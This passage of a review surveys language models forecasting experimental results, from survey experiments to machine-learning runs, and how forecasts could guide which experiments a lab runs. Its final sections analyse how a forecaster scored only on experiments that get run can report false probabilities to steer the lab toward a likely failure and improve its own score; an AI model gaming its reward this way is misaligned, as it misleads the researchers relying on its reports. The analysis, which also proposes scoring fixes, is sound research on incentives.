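In *LabBench*, a related test of laboratory judgement, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Both models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. These scores don't measure how well the models would predict the result of an experiment that someone else had chosen.

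### Twice the real effect

Social scientists have tested numerical predictions on a larger scale. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In a typical survey experiment, some participants see a message, others see a different one or none, and researchers compare their answers to a question. Ashokkumar and colleagues described many hypothetical respondents to GPT-4 and asked how each person would answer under each condition. They used the difference between the average answers as the predicted effect, rather than asking GPT-4 for the effect size directly.

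*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. The published version covers 469 effects and found GPT-4 about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of many people. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the model's training cutoff, so memory can't explain it. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

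The predicted effects were about twice the size of the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who wasn't part of the study. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. Suppose three messages change people's answers by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6. The correlation is perfect, but the errors are 1, 2 and 3 points, the same as if the model had predicted no effect for any message. In general, predicting double the true effect every time gives the same squared error as always predicting zero.

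If the forecasts consistently predict effects twice as large as the real ones, a researcher can correct them by halving every prediction. Someone first has to run enough experiments to learn the right factor and check that it holds for new topics. Even uncorrected forecasts could help a researcher pick the strongest of several messages. They would mislead a researcher deciding how many participants to recruit, because detecting an effect half as large as expected takes about four times as many people.

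The exaggeration may come from how the model simulates people. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated survey respondents exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. If simulated people in the same situation answer too much alike, any difference between two situations will probably look too large. Asking the model directly for the expected effect might avoid this, and would take much less compute than simulating a whole sample.

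In a smaller test, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of the effects in one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5, the previous generation. These figures come from a single experiment and could be quite different in another.

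Training on experimental outcomes seems to improve predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 past experiments. The strongest model's predictions matched the actual distribution of answers 36% more closely on studies it had never seen. This is closer to training a model to forecast experiments than BrainBench's extra training on papers was, because the model learned from participants' responses rather than written accounts of them.

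A model that predicted past studies well may still be wrong about the next one, and the danger is greatest when researchers use its forecast instead of running the experiment. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a common practice in which researchers check simulated participants against real ones in a related setting and then treat the two as interchangeable. It calls this approach heuristic and notes that there is little agreement on what would make such simulations valid.

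### Grading against an experiment nobody has run yet

All of these studies graded answers against recorded results rather than running new experiments, so a model gets credit for matching the recorded result even when repeating the experiment would give a different one.

Published findings fail to replicate often enough to affect how forecasters are graded. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a large replication project across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a reported effect a 50% chance of appearing in a new run. If nearly every published paper reports an effect, the forecaster's squared error against the published record is 0.25, while a forecaster that always answers "yes" scores almost perfectly.

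A neuroscience version would have to start from a protocol instead of an abstract. Suppose a laboratory plans to silence one brain region in mice and measure the firing rate of neurons in another. Before the forecast, the protocol has to fix the number of animals, the recording method, the rules for discarding bad recordings and the analysis code. The forecaster then gives an expected percentage change, or a probability for each of several ranges, including one around zero. A program scores the sealed forecast once the recordings are available, whether or not the result is publishable.

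Biological variation makes these experiments expensive. If the change in firing rate has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between animals, a comparison of two groups of ten has a standard error of about 9 points. Each group needs 32 animals for a real difference of 10 points to be twice its standard error. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy, with each test slow and costly. Preparing the animals and recording from them could take months, so a developer would get few graded forecasts to train on, and each training episode would be long.

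Recordings that nobody has analysed are an easier place to start. A program could hide the recordings from the forecaster, describe how the experimenters made them, and run a new analysis after the forecaster makes its prediction. The result would still be new, and it could arrive within minutes. Behavioural experiments are also good candidates, because software can recruit participants online, assign them to conditions and measure their reaction times, without anyone having to judge the forecast.

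Parts of laboratory biology already have measurements that suit this kind of grading. *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a project in which Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After screening, a laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 met a binding standard set in advance. A forecaster could estimate each design's chance of success before the test. Giving all 211 the overall success rate of 8% would produce an average squared error of 0.074, and a forecaster would need a lower error to show that it could tell good designs from bad ones.

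## Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments

A developer who wanted thousands of new results to train a forecaster on would probably start with machine-learning experiments. Each experiment is already a program, its result is usually one number, such as a loss or a share of correct answers, and a small run finishes within minutes. By contrast, a forecast about a protein design cannot be scored until a laboratory has tested the design.

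Even so, many tests of forecasters in this field use results that already existed, because running many experiments is expensive even when each one is cheap. Tests range from choosing between two published ideas, which least resembles a sealed forecast, to predicting the score of an experiment that nobody had run before the study, which resembles one most.

### Which of two published ideas wins

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked which of two ideas with the same goal would win on more benchmarks. For example, both ideas might be methods of jailbreaking (getting a language model to break its safety rules), and the benchmarks would measure how often each method succeeds.

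Wen and colleagues built the pairs by having a language model read papers from leading AI conferences, extract the results, and summarise each idea without them. Papers often describe their baselines (the older methods they compare against) in only a line or two, so their software instead fetched and summarised the paper that introduced each baseline. They paired ideas only within a paper, since two papers may use different settings. An idea that scored better than the other on four out of five benchmarks counted as the winner, however narrow the margins. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, leaving 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, the training-data cutoff for GPT-4.1, which they later fine-tuned.

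The most common mistake in automatic extraction was getting a metric's direction wrong. A high attack success rate, for example, is good in a paper about attacks but bad in one about defences. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the papers. They lost money for errors that a colleague caught, and the colleague earned a reward. In each of four rounds, new annotators re-examined 400 pairs, and the share with a wrong label fell from 11% in the first to 2.5% in the last. Nobody checked the 6,000 training pairs, so at least a tenth of their labels are probably wrong.

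The finished system combines the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with a program that finds and summarises related papers from before the cutoff. It picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs, while GPT-4.1 with the same paper search but no fine-tuning scored 51.4%. Fine-tuning on the winners alone produced the gain. When Wen and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning, keeping only reasoning that reached the right answer, it scored 48%.

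Authors rarely publish a method that loses to its own baselines, so a forecaster could do well just by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older idea had won. They also had a language model suggest hundreds of other possible shortcuts, such as preferring ideas with more mathematics. For the 289 they could test, the system averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut favored the winner and 68.5% on pairs where it favored the loser. The system seems to rely on such cues only a little.

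### What guessing scores when the order changes

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Wen and colleagues showed every pair of ideas in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model picked the right idea both times. Under this rule, guessing independently each time scores 25% on average, and always picking the first option scores zero. Guessing averages 50% only if the guesser sticks with the same idea in both orders.

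Wen and colleagues describe untuned models as no better than random guessing. The abstract for the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* repeats this claim, the figure of 1,585 pairs and all the main scores. But what a score of 51.4% means depends on what the model does when it can't identify the winner. Let k be the share of pairs where it can identify the winner without guessing.

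- If it guesses on the rest but sticks to each guess, the score is k + (1 − k)/2, which makes k about 3%.
- If it flips a coin each time, the score is k + (1 − k)/4, which makes k about 35%.
- If it always falls back on the first option, the score is simply k, or 51%.

The same score could therefore come from a model that can predict almost nothing or from one that can predict half the answers. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) uses the same rule and puts random guessing at 25%. It also reports that a small open model, Qwen3-8B, scored 2.7% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs without fine-tuning or reasoning. That is far below random guessing, so the model was almost certainly choosing answers by their position.

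An inconsistent answer isn't always a guess, either. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original piece of machine-learning research and a version with a planted flaw. When one of the more capable models picked the original in only one of the two presentation orders, its explanation still identified the flaw more than 86% of the time. That figure may not carry over to predicting benchmark results, which can't be found in the text the way a planted flaw can. Still, the untuned models of 2025 were probably better at this than Wen and colleagues concluded. Part of the rise to 77% may also come from more consistent answers rather than better judgement about research.

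### Forty-five pairs for the experts

To compare the system with human experts, Wen and colleagues gave 45 of the test pairs to 25 natural language processing researchers. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs, while the system was right on 64.4%. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after seeing the results, raises the human score to 60.0%.

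In whole numbers, those scores are 22, 29 and 27 pairs out of 45. A lead of seven pairs over the experts' majority vote is only suggestive. Suppose the system alone was right on 11 pairs and the majority vote alone was right on four. If both were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The system faced a stricter test, though, because it had to be right in both orders, while each expert answered once.

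The same paper contains one test that comes closer to a real forecast. Researchers had carried out 35 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, spending an average of 103 hours on each. None of the ideas had appeared online, so no model could have remembered the results. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with its baseline and dropped the ties, leaving 33 pairs. The system predicted 21 of them correctly (63.6%). But since every pair sets a new idea against an older method, a fixed rule like "the baseline always wins" would give the same answer when the order is swapped, and might also score well. That rule would have tied with the system if 21 of the new ideas had lost to their baselines.

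### Small models trained on leaderboards

Mule and colleagues wanted to know whether a much smaller model could learn the same skill. They built 11,488 pairs from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods on benchmarks until it shut down. Each question concerns one benchmark, so an idea can win on one benchmark and lose on another. All the training pairs and the main test pairs come from natural language processing. The accuracies below use the same order-swapping rule, so random guessing would average 25%.

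| Forecaster | Natural language processing | Other fields | Wen and colleagues' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untuned, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on the winners | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first, then by reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untuned, most reasoning | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters beat GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, by 16 points in the field it was trained on. In other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the lead disappeared. Both models did worse there, partly because the test in those fields doesn't require a minimum gap between the two scores, so it includes some near ties. But GPT-5's score fell 15 points while the fine-tuned model's fell 31, which suggests that much of what the fine-tuned model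 had learned was specific to language benchmarks.

On the pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best small model scored 67.5%, well above untuned GPT-4.1 but below the 77% scored by Wen and colleagues' own system. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the copy of the test that Mule and colleagues received had 1,750 pairs instead of 1,585.

There are two reasons to read the 77.1% cautiously. First, Mule and colleagues kept any idea from appearing in both training and testing, but they deliberately drew both sets from the same years, so the main test measures whether a model can fill gaps in a familiar period. That is easier than predicting what comes next. The test in other fields does use papers from 2024 onward. Second, a leaderboard compares results from different papers, so a method can rank higher because it started from a bigger model. A forecaster that detects this has learned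 little about the idea itself. Wen and colleagues paired ideas within papers to avoid this problem.

Large gaps between methods should be easier to predict than small ones, and for the fine-tuned model they were. It scored 71% when two ideas were about one standard deviation apart on the leaderboard and about 85% when they were two or three apart. GPT-5 showed no such improvement, scoring 62% on the closest pairs and 56% on the widest, though there were only 91 of the widest pairs.

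Mule and colleagues had hoped their models would explain their forecasts. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models mainly for naming the right winner, and the one that did best on the outside test gradually wrote less reasoning. It sometimes justified a choice by calling the idea more recent, even when neither description contained a date, so a researcher couldn't use its explanations to judge whether a forecast was good or just lucky.

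### A number for every idea

Predicting which idea will win doesn't require predicting how much it will gain, and published ideas have already been selected by their authors. Bansal and colleagues avoided both limits by having language models propose new ideas, testing them, and asking forecasters to predict their scores. The outcomes came from new runs, so no forecaster could have seen them in its training data.

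The experiments used eight tasks from past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive program. The tasks include spotting toxic comments, estimating taxi fares and cleaning up scanned documents. Each task started from a working program that would have ranked near the middle of the competition. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to that program, carried them out, and then proposed two more changes to each of the four results. That makes 12 ideas for each model on each task, or 288 in all, of which 269 were usable.

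Bansal and colleagues wanted a good spread of outcomes, so they asked for half the ideas to improve the score. For the other half, they asked for changes that a competent researcher might honestly suggest but that would make the score worse. Five models then predicted the new score from the task description, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the exact code change.

The tasks use different metrics, so a program converted every change to a common scale. It counted improvements as positive and divided each change by σ, the standard deviation of all the actual changes on the same task. In one text-classification task, for example, an idea cut the log loss from 0.432 to 0.361, which is a change of +0.071 before dividing by σ.

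### One setting, ten times stronger

One task is to identify a dog's breed from a photograph. Programs are scored by log loss, which is low when they give the correct breed a high probability. The existing program used a pretrained network to turn each photograph into 2,048 numbers and fitted a simple classifier to them. It then copied that classifier into the last layer of a neural network and trained the network further.

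GPT-6 Astra had instructions to propose a change that would make the score worse, without sabotaging the program or hinting at the expected direction. It suggested lowering a setting of the simple classifier, called C, from 0.3 to 0.03, which made the penalty on large weights ten times stronger. Its stated reason was that a more restrained classifier would be a better starting point with few photographs per breed and so many overlapping numbers.

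GPT-6 Astra was then instructed to edit the code and change nothing else, and an evaluation program ran it once with a 15-minute limit. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 were shown the same proposal and the edited lines. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would get worse by 1.29σ and Kimi K3 predicted that it would get worse by 0.17σ, but it improved by 1.00σ.

Opus 5.5, the best forecaster in the study, was off by 2.29σ. Kimi K3, the worst, was off by 1.17σ, and a forecast of "no change" would have been off by 1.00σ. GPT-6 Astra had been trying to make the score worse, so it misjudged the effect too. Perhaps the honest-sounding argument was right and the restraint prevented overfitting, while the later training restored whatever the classifier had lost. There was only one run, so some of the improvement may also have been luck.

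Other forecasts went much better. One task was to predict whether a request for free pizza on an internet forum would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, close to the actual 2.75σ, while Kimi K3 predicted a loss. This forecast depended on understanding the data, because a known giver is a strong hint that somebody sent a pizza. The dog-breed forecast depended instead on how a penalty affects two stages of training.

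### Half the variance

To summarise all 269 forecasts, Bansal and colleagues plotted each model's predicted changes against the actual ones and fitted a straight line. Their main measure is

R² = 1 − Σ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²,

where pᵢ is the predicted change for idea i, p̂ᵢ is the height of the fitted line at the actual change, and p̄ is the average prediction. If every point lay on the line, R² would be 1, and if the predictions had no linear relationship with the outcomes, it would be 0. With a single straight line, R² is also the square of the correlation. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, which is a correlation of 0.70. Fable 5.1 followed with 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra with 0.38, while two models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, reached 0.18 and 0.13.

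Forecasting accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one tabular-data task to 0.02 on identifying leaves. Each task has only about 34 ideas, so a few large outcomes can change these figures a lot. Even so, a laboratory would be unwise to assume that a forecaster's average accuracy applies to its own problem.

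More reasoning helped the three strongest models. The R² of Opus 5.5 rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about ideas they had written themselves. For most ideas, it also didn't matter much which model wrote the code.

Opus 5.5 predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas, and the other models for between 69% and 78%. These figures look less impressive because the proposer was told to make some ideas improve the score and others worsen it. Ideas meant to improve the score did so about two thirds of the time, and ideas meant to worsen it failed to improve it about four fifths of the time. A forecaster that could only detect which instruction the proposer had received would therefore get roughly 74% right, which is better than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 did. In an ordinary search, every idea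 is meant to improve the score, so forecasters wouldn't have this clue, and the outcomes would probably be closer together and harder to tell apart.

### Too timid or too bold

All five models underestimated large changes. When a score improved by 2σ, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2σ on average (fitted slope 0.61), and Kimi K3 about 0.5σ (fitted slope 0.21).

Making the forecasts larger to correct them would be a mistake. A good forecaster who can foresee only some of what determines a result should predict smaller changes than the most extreme ones that occur. If the predictions are right on average, so that ideas predicted to gain 1σ do gain 1σ on average, the slope of this line equals R². For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.49 but the slope was 0.61, so its predictions were somewhat too spread out.

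Dividing R² by the slope gives the average actual change per unit of predicted change, which is about 0.80 (0.49/0.61) for Opus 5.5 and about 0.62 for Kimi K3. A user should therefore shrink Opus 5.5's forecasts by about a fifth, much as a social scientist would halve GPT-4's predictions of survey effects. Like the correlation, R² is unaffected by such errors of scale, so using it as the reward would not train a model to get the size of an effect right.

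### How good a forecast could be

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea once, so they don't know how much of the other half of the variance is unpredictable noise. *TasteVal* estimates this share for a different set of experiments. Its predictors forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments that humans and AI systems had proposed while working on four machine-learning problems. For each, they received a description of the experiment and the scores of earlier experiments in the same series.

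Each forecast's error is the size of its miss divided by the typical change in score between earlier experiments, capped at 2 so that a few wild forecasts don't dominate the average. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608. To estimate the error that even a perfect forecaster would make, Jaffe and Sherburn, who built the benchmark, re-ran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds. The scatter in those results implies an unavoidable error of at least 0.211. The best models have an error of around 0.41, about halfway between the two figures. The true minimum is somewhat higher than 0.211, because the re-runs don't include the variation between different implementations of the same description.

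These experiments had already run when the models made their predictions, but the problems are private, so the results can't have leaked into training data. Bansal and colleagues gave their forecasters only the current score and no record of earlier attempts, so the forecasters here had an advantage.

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* tests how well forecasters can predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%, its settings and its code. It covers 682 real runs. Predicting that the curve stays where it is scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66, barely ahead of the 0.62 scored by a curve-fitting program that used no information about the experiment itself. The gap was much larger on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. None of the methods tried could reliably identify in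 advance which runs would fail.

In one set of runs that Zhao and colleagues trained for the same paper, a code change took effect only after the visible part of the curve, so a forecaster had to work out its effect from a description. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 put all 36 pairs of runs in the right order. Picking whichever run was ahead at the end of the visible curve was right 46% of the time. Pairs from one set probably share runs, so this is less evidence than 36 separate successes. It is still a clear case of a model predicting how a code change affects training without help from the curve.

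### Comparing winners with numbers

A 77% success rate on pairs and an R² of 0.49 can be put on roughly the same scale. If predicted and actual changes follow a joint bell curve with correlation r, a forecaster picks the better of two random ideas with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

For r = 0.70 this is about 75%. So Opus 5.5, with no special training, scores close to the system that Wen and colleagues had to fine-tune. But the two studies' pairs aren't equally hard. Wen and colleagues took theirs from papers whose authors had reason to think their method worked, whereas half the ideas in the Kaggle study were supposed to fail. Wen and colleagues also counted an answer as correct only if their system was right in both orders.

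The evidence for training on outcomes is strongest when a model is tested on the kind of question it trained on. Fine-tuning helped both GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B a great deal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a 9-billion-parameter model trained on public logs could match the best language model at forecasting loss curves. How well such training carries over to unfamiliar kinds of experiment is much less clear, because the small model's advantage disappeared outside natural language processing.

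The questions also differ in what they leave out. Wen and colleagues discarded ties, and Mule and colleagues kept only gaps of certain sizes in their main test, so neither forecaster had to recognise an idea that makes no difference. Many of the ideas in the Kaggle study had effects within a quarter of σ of zero, which is probably typical of real research. None of the three studies asked for a probability or a range, so they can't show how well a forecaster can identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong. The Kaggle programs had to finish within 15 minutes, whereas the runs that Lin and colleagues replaced with forecasts would have taken about 45 GPU-hours each. Bansal and colleagues list the small size of their tasks among the study's limitations, and their accuracy figures may not hold for runs that large.

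## Using forecasts to choose experiments

Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts account for about half of the variance in the results of small machine-learning experiments. A laboratory with sixteen proposed changes and enough computing time to test three also needs to know how much better its results would be if it used the forecasts to choose. The improvement depends on the pool of changes as well as on the forecaster.

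### What a forecast is worth

The value of information is how much it improves the expected outcome of the best decision someone can make. Suppose a laboratory has to train its next model with one of two recipes. Recipe A will certainly lower the loss by 0.004. Recipe B is equally likely to lower it by 0.010 or raise it by 0.010. Without a forecast, the laboratory should use A. With a perfect forecast of B, it would use B when B would lower the loss and A otherwise, which would lower the loss by 0.007 on average, so the forecast is worth 0.003. If A lowered the loss by 0.012, the same forecast would be worth nothing, because the laboratory would choose A whatever the forecast was.

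Running an experiment has the same kind of value, because a laboratory can try a change and keep it only if the loss falls. Suppose a forecaster expects one change to lower the loss by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.001, and another to raise it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.010. Suppose also that the effects follow a bell curve and that a run measures them exactly. The laboratory could adopt the first change without testing it, since a run would add less than 0.00001 to the expected improvement. The second change has a 42% chance of helping, and testing it would add about 0.003.

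A laboratory that always runs the change with the highest predicted gain can waste a run on a change whose result it already knows. To avoid this, it needs a forecast of how much the gain could vary, as well as of the gain itself. Wang and colleagues asked their forecasters only for a median, and they leave open how to balance immediate improvement against learning something useful for later decisions.

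### The square-root rule

If a forecaster is equally unsure about every change, the change with the highest predicted gain is also the best one to run. Bansal and colleagues state without proof that, on average, the top-ranked idea achieves √R² of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove the result behind this rule in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*.

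The proof assumes that predicted and actual gains follow a joint bell curve. Let μ be the average gain of the ideas, σ the standard deviation of their gains, and r the correlation between predicted and actual gains. If an idea's prediction is z standard deviations above the average prediction, its expected gain is

μ + rσz.

The laboratory runs the idea with the highest z. Among K ideas, the highest z averages e_K, the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard bell curve. The chosen idea therefore beats the average idea by

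rσe_K.

A perfect forecaster has r = 1 and beats it by σe_K. The ratio of the two gains is r, which equals √R² when R² comes from fitting a single straight line. Lee and colleagues note that geneticists call this formula the breeder's equation, which predicts how much a herd or crop improves when a breeder selects the best parents.

For sixteen ideas, e_K is about 1.77, so the best idea is expected to be 1.77σ above average. Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 gives r = 0.70, so its top choice is expected to be 1.24σ above average, nearly as good as the best of six ideas chosen at random (1.27σ). Six runs cost $762 at $127 each. Running only the top choice costs about $133, including about $6.30 for sixteen forecasts at the price Wang and colleagues paid. The top choice of Kimi K3, the weakest forecaster in the study, is expected to be only 0.64σ above average, slightly better than the best of two random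 ideas. If a laboratory ran Opus 5.5's top three ideas and kept the best, it would expect about 1.6σ.

These figures are all relative to the average idea, which may itself worsen the score. If the average idea worsens the score by 1σ, the best of sixteen improves it by 0.77σ and Opus 5.5's choice by 0.24σ, or about 31% as much.

The correlation may also be lower in an ordinary search. It comes from a study in which half the ideas were meant to make the score worse, which made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. The part of the gain that the forecaster can predict has a standard deviation of rσ. If the variance of that part were half as large, the top choice would be only 0.87 of the original σ above average. Real gains also may not follow a bell curve. A few changes may be far better than the rest, and a forecaster that ranks ordinary changes well might still miss them.

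Generating more candidates is a poor substitute for forecasting their results more accurately, because e_K grows very slowly with K. Lee and colleagues compare a forecaster that picks the better of two programs 61.5% of the time with one that does so 79.4% of the time. In the bell-curve model, the weaker forecaster would need 907 candidates to do as well as the stronger one does with eight.

### Past results in the prompt

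A research world model is a language model that predicts the measured effect of a proposed change before anyone runs the experiment. Wang and colleagues tested whether such a model chooses better experiments when given the results of earlier ones. They collected 2,653 results from nine research environments. Each environment has a starting recipe and a fixed way of measuring changes to it. Six involve training language models from scratch, two involve further training of existing models, and one involves making a finished model generate text faster.

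Claude Opus 5 was the forecaster in most of the tests. In the five environments where it could read past results from the same environment, those results raised the average rank correlation between its predictions and the real gains from 0.51 to 0.77. Results from other environments helped less, raising the average correlation across five pretraining environments from 0.63 to 0.73.

Past results also mattered more than the choice of language model. Wang and colleagues tried thirteen models in one environment, OLMo3-100M. The correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without past results and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with past results beat the best one without them. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

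To see what this does for choosing, Wang and colleagues repeatedly divided the test changes into random pools of sixteen and let each forecaster pick three. They measured regret, the gain lost because the best available change was not among those chosen:

regret = (best gain in the pool) − (best gain among the three chosen).

The table gives the average regret when past results came from the same environment. The nearest-neighbour method uses simple statistics to predict a change's gain from the most similar past changes.

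| Environment | Random choice | Opus 5, no records | Opus 5, with records | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M (bits per byte) | 0.0132 | 0.0028 | 0.0007 | 0.0018 |
| Diffusion model (bits per byte) | 0.0109 | 0.0031 | 0.0005 | 0.0018 |
| Mathematics training (percentage points) | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Code training (percentage points) | 4.16 | 2.20 | 0.83 | 2.12 |
| Generation speed (tokens per second) | 4.31 | 3.60 | 2.53 | 1.62 |

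Records cut Opus 5's regret by an average of 58% in these environments. When the records came from other environments, average regret fell by 52%, although regret rose slightly on Marin, one of the five targets.

The bell-curve model fits the first row quite well. It predicts that choosing three from sixteen with a correlation of 0.70 should give about 80% less regret than choosing three at random. Without records, Opus 5 had a rank correlation of 0.62 on OLMo3-100M and 79% less regret than random choice. The bell-curve model fits the last row less well. A good ranking of the whole pool doesn't guarantee a good top choice there, since Opus 5 with records ranked the changes to generation speed much better overall than the nearest-neighbour method did, but its regret was higher.

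Part of the remaining regret comes from luck that no forecaster could have predicted. Each gain is measured in a single run, so the change that looks best in a pool was often helped by a good seed. On OLMo3-100M, records reduced regret by 0.0021 bits per byte, which is less than half the standard deviation between runs of the reference recipe with different seeds.

Records can also lead to poor choices. The nearest-neighbour method wrongly favoured the Muon variant on Nanochat because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. Across the Nanochat pools, the method's average regret was 0.0153, nearly twice the 0.0083 from choosing at random. Opus 5 had a regret of 0.0022 with the same records. It also had access to the target recipe, and its prompt included an instruction to allow for differences between environments.

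Finally, Wang and colleagues simulated a longer search on OLMo3-100M, using 231 changes whose results they already had. In each of eight rounds, sixteen new changes became available, and the forecaster picked three from everything not yet chosen and then saw their results. Starting with 244 records from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8% compared with starting with none, and starting with 244 records from other environments raised it by 11.6%. These figures are averages over five searches, all drawing on the same 231 changes.

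The budget of 24 selections doesn't include the cost of the starting records. At $3 per GPU-hour, 244 typical runs in this environment would cost about $13,000, while the 24 selected runs would cost about $1,300. The records aren't worth buying just to improve one such search, but they are worth having if the laboratory has already run the experiments or can reuse the records in many searches.

### Experiments that nobody runs

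Wang and colleagues could measure regret because they had the results of all sixteen changes. A laboratory that runs only three doesn't have the other thirteen results, which distorts what it learns about the forecaster (the selection problem).

Testing only the ideas with the best forecasts can give a misleading picture of even an honest forecaster. In Bansal and colleagues' study, Opus 5.5's predictions were somewhat too spread out. Under the bell-curve model, it would predict its favourite of sixteen ideas to be about 1.54σ above average, when the real figure is 1.24σ. A laboratory that ran only the favourites would conclude that Opus 5.5 is too optimistic, and would not see that it is too pessimistic by the same amount about the ideas it ranks lowest.

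The problem gets worse if the laboratory rewards the forecaster for accuracy on the experiments it runs. Suppose change A has a 60% chance of lowering the loss and change B has a 10% chance. The laboratory runs whichever has the higher predicted chance and scores that forecast by squared error. If the forecaster reports these chances honestly, the laboratory runs A, and the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the laboratory runs B, and the expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The forecaster thus gets a better score by steering the laboratory toward a change that will probably fail, and the laboratory doesn't discover the false forecast for A because it never runs A.

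The same problem affects decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and an organisation uses the forecasts to pick one. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no symmetric scoring rule gives a forecaster good incentives when the organisation follows the natural rule of taking the option with the highest predicted chance of success. A symmetric scoring rule treats success and failure alike, so a forecast of 90% before a success scores the same as a forecast of 10% before a failure. Squared error is symmetric, so a sure failure is as attractive to the forecaster as a sure success.

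Some asymmetric rules work for a single forecaster, and Othman and Sandholm construct one. The earlier formula F² − (F − o)² also works in this example, with F equal to 1 if the loss falls and 0 if it doesn't. The term F² made no difference when the forecast couldn't affect which experiment ran, but here it adds 1 to the score if the loss falls. An honest forecast that leads the laboratory to run A has an expected score of 0.6² = 0.36, while a forecast that leads it to run B has an expected score of at most 0.01.

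This rule has drawbacks for research, though. The forecaster would get the same score if it gave B a 59% chance, so the laboratory could trust only its forecast for the winner. The forecaster also scores higher when experiments succeed, which gives it a stake in the results. The remedy doesn't extend to markets with several traders either. Othman and Sandholm prove that a trader in such a market can always gain by exaggerating.

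### Giving every experiment a chance

The computer scientists Yiling Chen and Ian Kash found a more general condition. As *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) summarises their result, strict incentives for honesty require a random choice in which every option has some chance. Let φ_k be the probability that the laboratory runs change k, which may depend on the forecasts. Let s(F_k, o_k) be a proper score for the forecast o_k when the result is F_k. If the laboratory runs change k, a program divides the score by φ_k. The forecaster's expected total is then

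Σ φ_k × E[s(F_k, o_k)] / φ_k = Σ E[s(F_k, o_k)].

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by changing which experiment the laboratory runs. The expected total is then a sum of ordinary proper scores, and an honest forecast is best for each. In the example, lying about A no longer avoids its error of 0.24, and adds (0.6 − 0.05)², or about 0.30, to the expected total. But if φ_k is zero for a change, its term drops out of the sum, and the forecaster can say anything about that change without affecting the score.

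The forecaster also has to expect the laboratory to run whichever experiment the draw selects. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know each option's exact probability of being selected, as long as they trust that every option has a chance.

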